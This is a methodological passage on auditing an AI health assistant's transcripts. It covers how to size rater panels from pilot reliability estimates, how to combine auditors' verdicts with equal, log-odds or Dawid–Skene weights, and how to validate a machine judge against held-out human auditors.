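| Comparing auditors' severity | Directly, from their means | With a model that allows for the transcripts each auditor scored | Only within groups, unless the team assumes that the batches are equally harmful |
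| Ranking transcripts | Severity cancels out | The team has to adjust for severity | Doubtful between batches |
| Resampling auditors | Draw whole auditors | Needs a method adapted to the overlaps | Draw batches, then auditors within them |

Having every auditor rate every transcript suits a pilot or a small audit. For a larger audit, overlapping subsets are usually the best choice, because they halve the work here and still link all the auditors through shared transcripts. Guo and colleagues used this design, with three of their six clinicians rating each answer. The resampling methods that Pandita and colleagues tested don't cover overlapping subsets, so the analysis needs more care.

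Batches are the easiest to organise, especially with hundreds of paid raters who each do one short session. The team can fix the main weakness of batches by adding the same ten transcripts to every batch. It should assign the remaining transcripts to batches at random.

In *PainterBench*, a test of how creatively AI agents draw, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) gave each rater one batch of 30 drawings, then rescaled each rater's scores to the same mean and spread. Rescaling removes differences in how severely raters score, but it also removes real differences between batches and the absolute level of the scores. It can work for ranking systems whose drawings are well mixed across batches, but it wouldn't work for checking the health assistant against a limit.

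### Sizing the panel from a pilot

The formula needs a value for r, which the team has to estimate from a pilot in which some auditors score some transcripts. When r is low, a small error in the estimate can greatly change the panel size. Guo and colleagues found a single-rater reliability of 0.087 for clinical accuracy, with a confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.159. By the formula, a panel would need 32 raters to reach a reliability of 0.75 if r is 0.087, but 16 at the upper end of the interval and 426 at the lower end.

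*PainterBench* shows why a team should plan with a single-rater reliability below its pilot estimate. In a pilot with 30 drawings, single-rater reliability for creativity was 0.33, so a panel would need seven raters to reach a reliability of 0.75. *PainterBench* instead used the lower 95% confidence bound, 0.21, and collected twelve ratings per drawing. In the main study, alpha for individual raters was 0.25, down from 0.31 in the pilot, and the panel's reliability was 0.80. If 0.25 is taken as the single-rater reliability, seven raters would have reached only 0.70.

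The pilot also has to resemble the main audit. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a similar warning about using a language model's ratings to reduce the number of human reviews. If a small or unrepresentative pilot overstates how well the model predicts human ratings, the team will plan too few reviews.

#### A plan for the health assistant

The company wants to send a transcript to a doctor if the panel's average harm score is 4 or more. It can accept an error of half a point, and the team sets a target of 0.75 for the panel's reliability.

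1. **Run the pilot.** Six trained auditors independently score the same 40 transcripts, which the team draws at random from the 100 in the audit. This takes 240 scores.

2. **Estimate the reliability of one auditor.** Suppose ICC(2,1) is 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.54, and single scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The team also recalculates the ICC without each auditor in turn.

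3. **Look for causes that more auditors won't fix.** If two groups of auditors are applying different standards, the team revises the rubric and runs a new pilot.

4. **Calculate the panel size at the lower end of the interval.** A reliability of 0.38 would call for five auditors, but 0.25 calls for nine. If the team hired five and the true value was 0.25, the panel's reliability would be only 0.63.

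5. **Check the error in points.** With nine auditors and a single-auditor reliability of 0.25, the margin is 1.96 × 0.8 × √(0.75/9) = ±0.45, which is within the half point that the company can accept.

6. **Assign the transcripts.** The team trains three more auditors, and all nine score all 100 transcripts, for 900 scores in total. If the rubric hasn't changed, the 240 pilot scores count towards these, leaving 660 to collect.

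7. **Add transcripts if the company also wants a violation rate.** With 100 transcripts, a rate of 5% is uncertain by about ±4 percentage points, however many auditors score each one. The team could draw another 900 transcripts and have each auditor check 100 of them alone for breaches of the medicine rule. That would reduce the margin to about ±1.4 points, not counting differences in how strictly the auditors apply the rule. If the auditors also give yes-or-no verdicts on the 100 shared transcripts, the team can estimate those differences.

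8. **Recalculate the reliability from the full set of scores.** If the average of nine auditors falls short of 0.75 or its margin exceeds half a point, the team adds auditors or tells the company that the scores are less precise than it planned.

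## Combining the auditors' scores, with and without weights

When nine auditors score the same transcript, a company needs to combine their scores into a consensus label, a single value that stands for the whole panel. It can weight all the auditors equally or give more weight to those who seem more reliable. Good weights correct some of the panel's mistakes, but bad ones make the labels worse than equal weights would.

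### Unweighted rules and what they discard

Here are three of the transcripts that Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev scored for harm, with three ways to combine their scores.

| Transcript | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Most common score | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | none | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 |

If the company sends every transcript with a score of 4 or more to a doctor, transcript 6 goes to the doctor under the median but not under the mean, because Dev's 2 pulls the mean below 4.

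The mean uses the size of every score, so one auditor with a different standard can shift it. The median is less affected by such an auditor, but it ignores how far the other scores are from the middle. If five of nine auditors give a score of 1 and four give a 5, the median is 1, even though four auditors thought the advice could kill someone. The mean is 2.8, which also hides the split because it suggests moderate harm, and no auditor thought the harm was moderate.

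For yes-or-no verdicts, the usual rule is a majority vote. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), for example, used the majority verdict of three medical experts as the reference for checking an automated auditor. With three auditors, a majority vote discards flags raised by only one of them. When three auditors checked the better health assistant, 11 transcripts got flags from at least two auditors and another 19 got a flag from only one, so the majority rule passes those 19.

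Whether that is sensible depends on the mistakes auditors make. Suppose each of three auditors independently flags 60% of real violations and 5% of clean transcripts.

| Rule | Violations caught | Clean transcripts wrongly flagged | Reported rate if the true rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 65% | 0.7% | 10% |
| Any one flag | 94% | 14% | 26% |

A team screening for dangerous answers might accept any one flag and then recheck the flagged transcripts. Neither rule gives a reliable violation rate, since accepting any one flag overcounts violations and the other rule undercounts them.

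Panels with an even number of auditors also need a rule for ties. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) combines votes from language models, using software that breaks ties alphabetically. With the labels "no" and "yes", that rule would pass the assistant on every tie, so it is better to send ties to another person.

Auditors can also discuss each disputed transcript until they agree. Discussion can correct oversights, because one auditor may point to a line that another missed. But the auditor who argues most confidently may sway the others, and readers can't tell how close the decision was unless the team keeps the original scores.

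Some teams keep only the items on which the auditors agreed. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a chatbot that guides people's reflection, built its reference labels this way. The items kept are probably easier than those dropped, and dropping items can change a result. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of how AI companions describe themselves, two coders agreed on only 58 of 100 pairs of descriptions. Using a language model's labels, the audit put one rate at about a quarter. Correcting that rate with the 58 agreed pairs raised it to roughly a third. Correcting it with either coder's labels for all 100 pairs raised it to between half and three fifths, so the consensus estimate was lower than the estimate from either coder alone.

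### The best weights for auditors of known accuracy

Suppose an auditor gives the right verdict with probability p, whether or not the transcript breaks the rule. A "yes" from this auditor is p/(1 − p) times as likely on a violation as on a clean transcript, so it multiplies the odds of a violation by that number. A "no" divides the odds by the same number. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, the team can apply these factors one after another. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each auditor the weight

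w = log(p / (1 − p))

If violations and clean transcripts are equally common, the best verdict is "yes" when the auditors who said "yes" have more total weight than those who said "no". Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other way of combining the verdicts is right more often. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) extends this result to auditors whose accuracy has to be estimated.

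With natural logarithms, an auditor with an accuracy of 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, one with 0.7 has 0.85, one with 0.8 has 1.39 and one with 0.9 has 2.20. An auditor who guesses has a weight of zero. An auditor who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so a "yes" from that person counts as evidence for "no".

| Accuracy of three auditors | Weights | Majority is right | Weighted vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
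| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.20, 0.41, 0.41 | 79% | 90% |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.39, 0.85, 0.85 | 83% | 83% |

*Cost-Aware LLM-Based Online Dataset Annotation* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) gives a formula the team can use to check these percentages. For each group of auditors that holds more than half of the total weight, it takes the probability that exactly those auditors are right, then adds these probabilities together. For the majority vote in the first row, all three auditors are right 32.4% of the time, the best auditor and exactly one other are right 43.2% of the time, and only the two weaker ones are right 3.6% of the time, for a total of 79.2%.

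In the first row, the best auditor outweighs the other two together, so the weighted vote always matches that auditor's verdict. In the second row, the two weaker auditors have a combined weight of 1.69 and can outvote the best one, so the weighted vote matches the majority vote on every transcript. When two auditors each have an accuracy of 0.7, weighting changes the result only if the third auditor's accuracy is above about 0.845.

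Weighting can't improve on the better of two auditors either. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that the best rule in this case is to follow the more accurate person whenever the two disagree. A team with two auditors might as well have the more accurate one score everything, or add a third auditor.

When violations are rare, the prior odds count as an extra vote for "no". If 15% of transcripts break the rule, "yes" must lead by more than 1.73. In the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, if only the best auditor flags a transcript, "yes" leads by 1.39, so the transcript passes.

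Many simple schemes use accuracy itself as the weight, without the logarithm. In *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), a worker's weight is the share of earlier questions on which the worker agreed with the consensus. If three auditors each score above 50%, such weights never change the majority verdict, because any two weights add up to more than 1 and no single weight can exceed 1.

For graded scores, the counterpart is a weighted mean in which each auditor's weight is one divided by the variance of their errors. If the errors of three auditors have standard deviations of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 points, the plain mean has an error of 0.40, no better than the most precise auditor alone, while the weighted mean has an error of 0.33. The team should correct for severity first, because a constant error doesn't add to the variance.

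### Estimating each auditor's reliability

The formulas require each auditor's accuracy, which nobody knows in advance. A team can estimate it from transcripts with known answers, from the auditor's agreement with colleagues, or from a statistical model of all the verdicts.

#### Test transcripts

The team mixes in some transcripts whose correct verdicts it has already settled and counts how often each auditor gets them right. It should count violations and clean transcripts separately. If an auditor flags 16 of 20 violations and passes 19 of 20 clean transcripts, the auditor's sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.95. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) estimates error rates this way when true labels are available.

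The answers have to come from outside the panel. The person responsible for the medicine rule could decide them, or the team could write transcripts that break the rule in a particular way. If all the test violations are blatant, every auditor will look good, and the weights will be a poor measure of who catches the subtle ones. Auditors also shouldn't be able to tell which transcripts are tests.

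Risk analysts have used a similar approach for decades. In a method developed by Roger Cooke, experts give ranges for uncertain quantities, including some whose true values the analyst knows and the experts don't. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true values about as often as they should, and those who score too low get no weight. Researchers have long argued about how much these weights improve on equal ones for new questions. The method is a precedent for using test transcripts to set weights, but not for weighting by agreement, because it doesn't score experts against each other's answers.

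#### Agreement with the rest of the panel

When no answers are available, a team can compare each auditor with the others' majority verdict. Agreement with a fallible reference isn't the same as accuracy, though. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) gives the relationship for independent errors. If the reference is right with probability r and the auditor with probability p, they agree with probability

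rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)

If the reference is right 80% of the time, an auditor who is right 90% of the time agrees with it 74% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees with it 56% of the time. A 30-point gap in accuracy shrinks to an 18-point gap in agreement. The team could calculate each auditor's accuracy from their agreement rate if it knew how often the reference was right, but it usually doesn't.

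### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that estimates the true labels and each auditor's error rates together. It describes each auditor with a table of how often they give each label for each true label. For a yes-or-no verdict, the table reduces to the auditor's sensitivity and specificity. The calculation usually starts from the majority verdicts, then alternates between estimating the error rates from the labels and updating the labels using those error rates.

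1. **Estimate the auditors.** Treat the current probability of a violation in each transcript as correct, and calculate each auditor's sensitivity and specificity and the overall violation rate.
2. **Estimate the transcripts.** Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each transcript is a violation.

The team repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM.

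As an example of step 1, suppose four transcripts currently have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 of being violations, and Ana flagged only the first. The expected number of violations is 2.0. The transcript she flagged contributes 0.9 of that total, so her sensitivity is 0.9/2.0 = 0.45. The expected number of clean transcripts is also 2.0. The three she passed contribute 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.9, so her specificity is 1.9/2.0 = 0.95. The violation rate is 2.0/4 = 0.5.

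For step 2, take a different panel in which 15% of transcripts are violations. Auditor A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Auditors B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. If only A flags a transcript, there are two possible explanations:

- It is a violation that A caught and B and C missed: 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0216
- It is clean, and A flagged it by mistake: 0.85 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0767

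The probability of a violation is 0.0216 / (0.0216 + 0.0767) = 0.22. The same calculation gives the other patterns.

| Who flags the transcript | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.003 |
| Only B, or only C | 0.09 |
| Only A | 0.22 |
| B and C | 0.74 |
| A and one of the others | 0.89 |
| All three | 0.996 |

All three auditors are right on about 90% of transcripts, so weights based on overall accuracy would be nearly equal. The model treats them differently because they make different mistakes. A flag from B multiplies the odds of a violation by 12, and one from A by 9. But a pass from A divides the odds by 9, while a pass from B divides them by only 2.4, because B misses many violations.

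If the team calls anything above 0.5 a violation, the model gives the same result as the majority vote on every pattern here. The probabilities can still help the team choose which transcripts to check. A team that can check every transcript above 0.2 would check those that only A flagged, but not those that only B flagged. The team can also update the probability after each new verdict, as the labelling system in *CrowdAgent* (2025) does.

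#### Related models

A simpler version gives each auditor one accuracy instead of a full table. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that this version gives the same verdicts as the log-odds weighted vote, using accuracies that the model has estimated from agreement. In step 1, an auditor's accuracy is the average probability that the auditor's answers were correct.

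Another model, GLAD (2009), estimates each item's difficulty as well as each person's ability and the true labels. MACE (2013) tries to separate people who answer properly from those who answer without looking. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the family of models that includes the Rasch model. In a school test, these models estimate pupils' abilities from marked answers. Here the correct answers are unknown, so the model has to infer them too.

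Agreement alone isn't enough for any of these models to distinguish a panel that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong with the labels reversed. Starting the fit from the majority vote means assuming that the panel is mostly right.

### Do weights help in practice?

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, compared three rules using 12 simulated annotators. Five were experts with accuracies between 0.85 and 0.97, five were mediocre (0.58 to 0.72), and two were at or below chance (0.35 to 0.50). They labelled 1,500 items, half of them positive, and each item got three, five or seven votes. The table gives the share of correct labels, averaged over 60 runs.

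| Votes per item | Majority | Simple reliability weights | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |

Dawid–Skene beat majority vote by six to seven percentage points. A simpler weighting rule barely helped with three or five votes, and gained about two points with seven. It started every annotator at a weight of 1, added 0.1 for each vote that matched the consensus and subtracted 0.1 for each vote that didn't, up to a maximum of 2. Anyone who agreed with the consensus more often than not eventually reached the maximum, so experts and mediocre annotators ended up with the same weight. Going through the items up to 20 times made almost no difference.

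The result also depended on who was on the panel. When Beskorovainyi replaced the two worst annotators with mediocre ones, Dawid–Skene's advantage over majority vote fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. When annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, the advantage rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points, because only Dawid–Skene estimates the two kinds of mistake separately.

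These conditions suit Dawid–Skene well because the simulated annotators made independent mistakes, as the model assumes, and each labelled between 375 and 875 items on average. Human auditors may make the same mistakes as one another, and few audits collect that many verdicts per person.

Wullschleger and colleagues tested the models on real people's labels for six datasets with known answers. They measured success with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. Majority vote scored 0.81 and Dawid–Skene 0.84 on photographs of easily confused animals, and 0.69 and 0.77 on music genres. In another dataset, about 51 people labelled each image and the majority was right 99.2% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The item response models scored best on four of the six datasets, but only by small margins.

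Other evidence favours equal weights. de-Marcos and colleagues chose a majority vote partly because earlier studies found that it beat Dawid–Skene with 10 to 20 annotators of fairly high quality. Rozza and colleagues note that when people combine probability forecasts, equal weights are often competitive with weights fitted to known answers. But in their own test, where nine small language models answered 1,560 questions, a weighted combination was 5.5 points more accurate than an equal-weight one. Weights estimated from agreement did about as well as weights fitted to the correct answers.

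Differences in skill explain much of this conflict. According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), majority voting works well when most people are similarly accurate, although several earlier comparisons had ranked Dawid–Skene among the best methods. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs an example favoring each method. Dawid–Skene does better when most workers answer at random, because it finds the few experts whom the majority would outvote. Majority voting does better when each worker is good at only one of two kinds of item, because Dawid–Skene gives most of the weight to specialists in one kind and mislabels the other.

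An audit panel trained on a shared rubric probably resembles a group of similar annotators more than a crowd with many guessers, so weighting will often help only a little. An auditor who is good at judging advice about medicines could be poor at judging advice about self-harm, so a team that uses weights should estimate them separately for each criterion.

### How far to trust the combined probability

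Dawid–Skene gives each transcript a probability, and a team may also treat the majority's vote share as a probability. These probabilities are calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the labels given 80% confidence are correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on 39 human-labelled datasets. On average, majority voting was underconfident and Dawid–Skene was overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.0 percentage points for majority voting and 13.6 for Dawid–Skene.

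The share of auditors who vote for a verdict is a misleading estimate of the chance that the verdict is right. If three independent auditors are each right 80% of the time, and violations and clean transcripts are equally common, a two-to-one verdict has a vote share of 67% but is right 80% of the time. A unanimous verdict has a vote share of 100% but is right 98.5% of the time. Across all verdicts, the vote share averages 84%, while the majority is right 90% of the time.

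Singer and colleagues prove that the best possible combination is perfectly calibrated if the model behind it is correct. Dawid–Skene is overconfident, so its assumptions or its estimates must be wrong. A likely cause is that annotators make the same mistakes.

The researchers also tested a correction called temperature scaling. For a yes-or-no verdict, it raises the odds to the power 1/T, where the team chooses T to fit items with known answers. With T = 2, a probability of 0.74 becomes 0.63 and 0.996 becomes 0.94. The order of the transcripts doesn't change. The correction reduced the average gap from 13.6 to 5.9 points for Dawid–Skene, but only from 12.0 to 10.6 for the majority. When Singer and colleagues averaged the two methods' probabilities before applying the correction, the majority's gap fell further, to 8.5 points.

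The size of the error varied between datasets, so its direction is a better guide. On 800 sentence pairs, each labelled by ten people, the gap was 16.9 points for majority vote and 6.8 for Dawid–Skene. An audit team should check its own probabilities against test transcripts before using them to decide which cases to review.

### The risks of weighting by agreement

#### Marking auditors against their own votes

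Including an auditor's own vote in the consensus makes that auditor look more accurate. Suppose a panel has two auditors who are right 70% of the time and one who tosses a coin. The coin-tosser agrees with each colleague half of the time but with the panel's majority 71% of the time, because the coin decides the result whenever the other two disagree. If an auditor with 70% accuracy replaced the coin-tosser, that auditor would agree with the majority 79% of the time. A 20-point difference in accuracy would therefore appear as only an 8-point difference in agreement with the majority.

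In Beskorovainyi's simulation, even the two worst annotators ended with a median weight of 1.9 out of 2 when each item had three votes. Beskorovainyi suggests this happened because each vote made up a third of the consensus it was scored against, and the consensus was wrong on about a fifth of the items.

De-Marcos and colleagues compare each of their 11 language models with the majority of all 11. This is circular because the majority includes the model's own vote, though they argue that drawing the consensus from all the models avoids circularity. The effect is smaller on a large panel. With ten colleagues who are right 70% of the time, the coin-tosser would agree with the majority only 55% of the time.

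Comparing each auditor with the majority of the others removes the auditor's own vote. It doesn't remove mistakes that the others share.

#### Shared errors

Dawid–Skene assumes that auditors make their errors independently, so it counts each matching flag as separate evidence. In the worked example, the probability of a violation was 0.74 when only B and C flagged the transcript. If C copies B, the second flag adds no information and the probability is 0.19. The model would still give 0.74 or more, and it would probably also estimate lower error rates for both auditors because they always agree.

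Copying is an extreme case, but auditors who trained together or misread the same clause of the rubric can have a similar effect. Rozza and colleagues tried adding to their model a wrong answer that could attract several voters at once. To do the same, an audit team would need to know which auditors are likely to share mistakes.

#### Too few ratings

A few lucky verdicts can produce bad weights. Suppose three auditors are each right 70% of the time, so their majority is right 78% of the time. A team tests each of them on ten transcripts, and one gets nine right while the others get six each. Log-odds weights based on these scores let the lucky auditor outvote both colleagues, so the panel's accuracy falls to 70%. The chance that at least one of three such auditors gets nine or ten right is 38%.

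One remedy is to pull the estimates towards the panel's average. The team could add 20 imaginary test transcripts for each auditor and assume that everyone got 14 right, which matches the panel's average of 70%. The estimates become 0.77, 0.67 and 0.67, and the two auditors with lower estimates can again outvote the lucky one. Elumar and colleagues use a related correction for language models. They pull accuracy estimates towards 50%, because estimates made without known answers can produce overconfident weights.

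Dawid–Skene needs even more data because it has to estimate the correct answers as well. If 15% of 100 transcripts contain violations, only about 15 transcripts can be used to estimate an auditor's sensitivity, the share of violations the auditor catches. Even if the team knew which 15, an estimate of 0.6 would be uncertain by about ±25 percentage points.

#### A strict auditor who is right

Suppose 20 of 100 transcripts break the medicine rule. Ten violations are obvious, and all three auditors flag them. The other ten are subtle, and only Carla flags them. Nobody flags a clean transcript. Carla is right on all 100 transcripts, and Ana and Ben are each right on 90.

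Dawid–Skene gives the opposite result. It starts from the majority verdicts, which Ana and Ben match perfectly, and counts Carla's ten extra flags as mistakes. The next round changes nothing, so the model estimates a violation rate of 10% instead of 20% and rates Carla the least accurate of the three. More transcripts of the same kind would produce the same estimates with higher confidence.

Wullschleger and colleagues warn that these models may give low ability scores to people with valid minority views. The models would have given less weight to the strict psychiatrist in the study of mental health chatbots, although that psychiatrist's reading of the rubric was defensible. When auditors disagree about what the rule means, the weights mostly reflect which reading is more popular.

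Dropping an auditor has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. *The Granularity Gap*, which audits flattery, withdrew a kappa of 0.71 that its author could not reproduce. The figure seems to come from an early draft, where it covered 18 responses and three annotators, chosen after a fourth, who agreed with no one, was excluded. On the responses that all five annotators rated, kappa was 0.31.

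### When to leave the weights equal

Equal weights should be the default. A team has a good case for changing them only if it can meet four conditions:

1. **The auditors apply the same standard.** If two of them read the rule differently, the company should settle its meaning first.
2. **Each auditor has scored enough test transcripts.** About 50 is a reasonable minimum, with at least 20 violations among them, including subtle ones. With 50, an accuracy of 0.7 is still uncertain by about ±13 points.
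3. **The weights would change some verdicts.** In a panel of three with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, they wouldn't, so the team can save itself the trouble.
4. **The weighted verdicts are better on test transcripts that the team didn't use to set the weights.** If the two rules differ on ten of these and the weighted verdict is right on seven, that is weak evidence, because a coin would do at least as well 17% of the time. Nine out of ten would be convincing.

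A team that can't meet these conditions can still use Dawid–Skene to decide what to investigate. If the model gives one auditor a low specificity, somebody outside the panel should read a sample of the transcripts that only this auditor flagged. In the example with Carla, this check would have revealed the ten subtle violations.

If the team uses weights, it should fix them before it knows which assistant or outcome they favour, pull them towards the panel's average, and cap them so that no auditor can outvote everyone else. It should also repeat the analysis leaving out each auditor in turn, as Li and colleagues did in their comparison of an AI system with audiologists, because a weighted result can depend heavily on one person.

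The report should give both the weighted and the equal-weight results, and list each auditor's weight and where it came from. If the assistant passes under one weighting and fails under the other, someone outside the panel should judge the transcripts on which the two differ. There are usually few of them, and reading them is more informative than arguing about the weights.

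## Comparing a machine judge with the auditors

Nine auditors can't score every conversation the health assistant has, so the company would like a machine judge, a language model that applies the same rubric, to score the rest. To measure how closely the judge's scores match the auditors', the audit team has it score the same 100 transcripts they scored.

Researchers often measure the judge's agreement with the panel's consensus label and compare it with the agreement between pairs of auditors, a comparison that favours the judge.

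### Why a consensus is easier to match than a person

Suppose three auditors are each right on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 68% of transcripts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority verdict of all three is right 90% of the time. A machine judge that is also right 80% of the time will agree with that majority on 74% of transcripts.

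The judge is exactly as accurate as each auditor but appears six points better because it is compared with the majority vote, while the auditors are compared with each other. When two auditors disagree, either may have made a mistake. The majority vote has already removed many of those mistakes, so the judge disagrees with it less often.

Averaging graded scores has the same effect. The fair yardstick is a held-out auditor, a person whose scores the team compares with the average of the rest of the panel. If the team knows only r, the average correlation between pairs of auditors, it can still estimate what a held-out auditor would achieve. The Spearman–Brown formula gives R, the reliability of the average of the other auditors, and then

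expected correlation of one auditor with the others' average = √(r × R)

This assumes that the auditors are equally reliable and that their errors are independent.

| Average correlation between pairs | One auditor against 2 others | Against 5 others | Against 15 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

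The adjustment matters most when auditors agree poorly and the panel is large. If the nine auditors' harm scores correlate with each other at 0.38 on average and the judge correlates at 0.55 with their mean, the judge does about as well as a single auditor, who would correlate at about 0.56 with the mean of the other eight. Comparing 0.55 with 0.38 would make the judge seem far better than a person.

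### Sixteen managers and one judge

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score business advice written by another language model. To validate the judge, they asked 16 practising managers to rate some of the advice from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' mean scores, while the average correlation between pairs of managers was 0.158. They conclude that the judge matches the panel more consistently than any single expert matches another.

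One pair of managers reached a correlation of 0.88. More importantly, the judge's 0.715 should be compared with about 0.34, not 0.158. By the formula above, 0.34 is roughly how well one manager would correlate with the average of the other fifteen. The judge's correlation is still about twice that.

An advantage of this size could be real. If the managers share a standard but apply it erratically, a rater who applied it perfectly would correlate at about 0.87 with the panel's mean. A language model could well apply that standard more consistently than a manager does.

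The evidence for it is thin, though. The managers rated advice for only ten scenarios, so each gave 40 scores, and the four scores for one piece of advice aren't independent. If all 40 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's correlation would run from about 0.50 to 0.84. If the sample size is effectively ten, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which includes 0.34.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the judge's scores were higher or lower overall than the managers'. The managers' mean was 4.58 and the judge's was 3.53, and only 57.5% of the judge's scores were within a point of the managers' mean. With a pass mark of 4, the managers would pass the average piece of advice and the judge would fail it. The managers' high scores also help to explain why they agreed so poorly, since scores near the top of the scale vary little. Ozturk Birim and colleagues mainly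 used the judge to compare advice given under different conditions, which depends less on how high or low its scores are overall.

### Holding out each auditor in turn

A team that has kept every auditor's scores doesn't need the formula. For each of the nine auditors, it can compare both that auditor's scores and the judge's with the average of the other eight auditors.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to three datasets from software engineering. In the first, six people had rated 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes on their code changes, on how well the messages explained what had changed and why. In the second, nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The third had three ratings for each of 1,163 code summaries. For each dataset, the paper used the machine judge that had done best in the original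 study.

The figures below are Krippendorff's alphas. They compare the held-out person with the median of the other raters, and the judge with the median of the whole panel.

| What they rated | Judge | People with each other | Held-out person | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, what changed | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
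| Code readability | Mistral Large | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Content of Java summaries | GPT-4-turbo | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Content of Python summaries | GPT-4-turbo | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the second and third rows, the judge scores higher than the agreement between people but lower than the held-out person, so whether the judge or the people come out ahead depends on which comparison is used. The judge's shortfall against the held-out person is small for the reasons behind a change and wasn't statistically significant for readability.

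#### Items that divide people

Machine judges often look best on the items that people dispute most. For half of the commit messages, the six ratings of how well the message explained the reason for a change spanned at least two points on a five-point scale. On these messages, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the panel's median, while people had an alpha of 0.40 with each other. A held-out person reached 0.57, which was not significantly lower than GPT-4's result.

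He and colleagues checked this result in several ways. Overall, GPT-4 did about as well as a person on contested messages. When three raters decided which messages were contested and the other three supplied the scores, GPT-4 led by 0.03. When GPT-4 and the held-out person faced the same five raters, who also decided which messages were contested, the person led by 0.04, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.12. When they compared GPT-4 with individual raters instead of a median, it kept a small but significant lead of 0.07.

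Choosing items because people disagree about them creates a second bias. Suppose the team picks the transcripts on which Ana and Ben gave opposite yes-or-no verdicts. Their agreement on these is 0% because of how the team chose them. Carla has to agree with exactly one of them every time, so her rates of agreement with the two average 50%, the same as if she had flipped a coin for each verdict.

The code summaries show how large this effect can be. Where all three raters gave different scores for content, people's agreement was close to zero, but GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. The researchers then had one rater play the judge and counted a summary as contested if the other two disagreed. The human judge led those two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led them by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Much of the machine's apparent superiority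 is therefore an advantage that any outsider would have.

The same bias works against the judge on items where people are unanimous, because their agreement there is 1.00 by definition. When raters other than the held-out person decided which commit messages counted as unanimous, human agreement fell to 0.93 on what had changed and 0.76 on why, but GPT-4 was still significantly worse. In ratings of code readability, a similar check reduced Mistral Large's shortfall on the least disputed code from 0.27 to 0.13, and the shortfall was no longer significant.

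#### Newer judges

Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges. On the reasons behind a change, their alphas were between 0.60 and 0.64, below GPT-4's 0.75. CodeVisionary, a method in which several AI agents negotiate a score, reached 0.52 for readability, above the held-out person's 0.40, and its lead was significant in one of the checks. But the students barely agreed on what readable code is, so a close match with their median is weak evidence of good judgement.

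#### A single score for ranking judges

He and colleagues also propose a summary score, Human-Ceiling Agreement. It is 0 for a judge that draws its scores at random from the panel's overall distribution and 1 for a judge that is as close to individual raters as they are to each other.

The score weights each item by the average distance between a random score and the human ratings, minus the average distance between the human ratings, with a minimum of 0. Suppose raters use all five points of a scale equally often. If three of them give an item a 5, a random score is 2 points away on average and the raters are 0 points apart, so the weight is 2. If they give it a 1, a 3 and a 5, they are further apart than random scores would be, so the weight is 0.

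GPT-4 scored 0.87 for why a change was made and 0.75 for what had changed. In the 0.87 score, the contested half of the messages carried only 17% of the weight. The score is useful for ranking judges on clear cases, but it barely measures performance on disputed transcripts, where a team may most want help.

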